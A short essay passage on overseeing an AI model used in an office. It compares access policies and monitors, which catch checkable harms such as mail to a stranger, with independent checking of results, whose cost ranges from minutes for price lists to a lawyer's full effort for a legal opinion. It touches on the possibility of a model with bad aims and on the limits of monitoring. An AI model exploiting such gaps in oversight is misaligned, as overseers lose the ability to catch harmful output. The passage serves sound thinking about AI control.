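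The case for policies is stronger for harms that people can describe in terms a monitor can check, such as mail to a stranger. A policy protects against these harms whatever the model's aims, and relying on those aims instead gives up that protection. When the harm lies in the meaning of an edit or an answer, tighter access rules mostly stop legitimate work. The alternative to trusting the model is to check the result independently, which takes much more effort for some tasks than others. The manager can compare two price lists in a minute, or run the new invoice script on last month's orders and compare the bills. Checking a long legal opinion may take a lawyer as long as writing one, and an office that cannot afford the lawyer is relying on the model's aims and competence, however good its monitor is.
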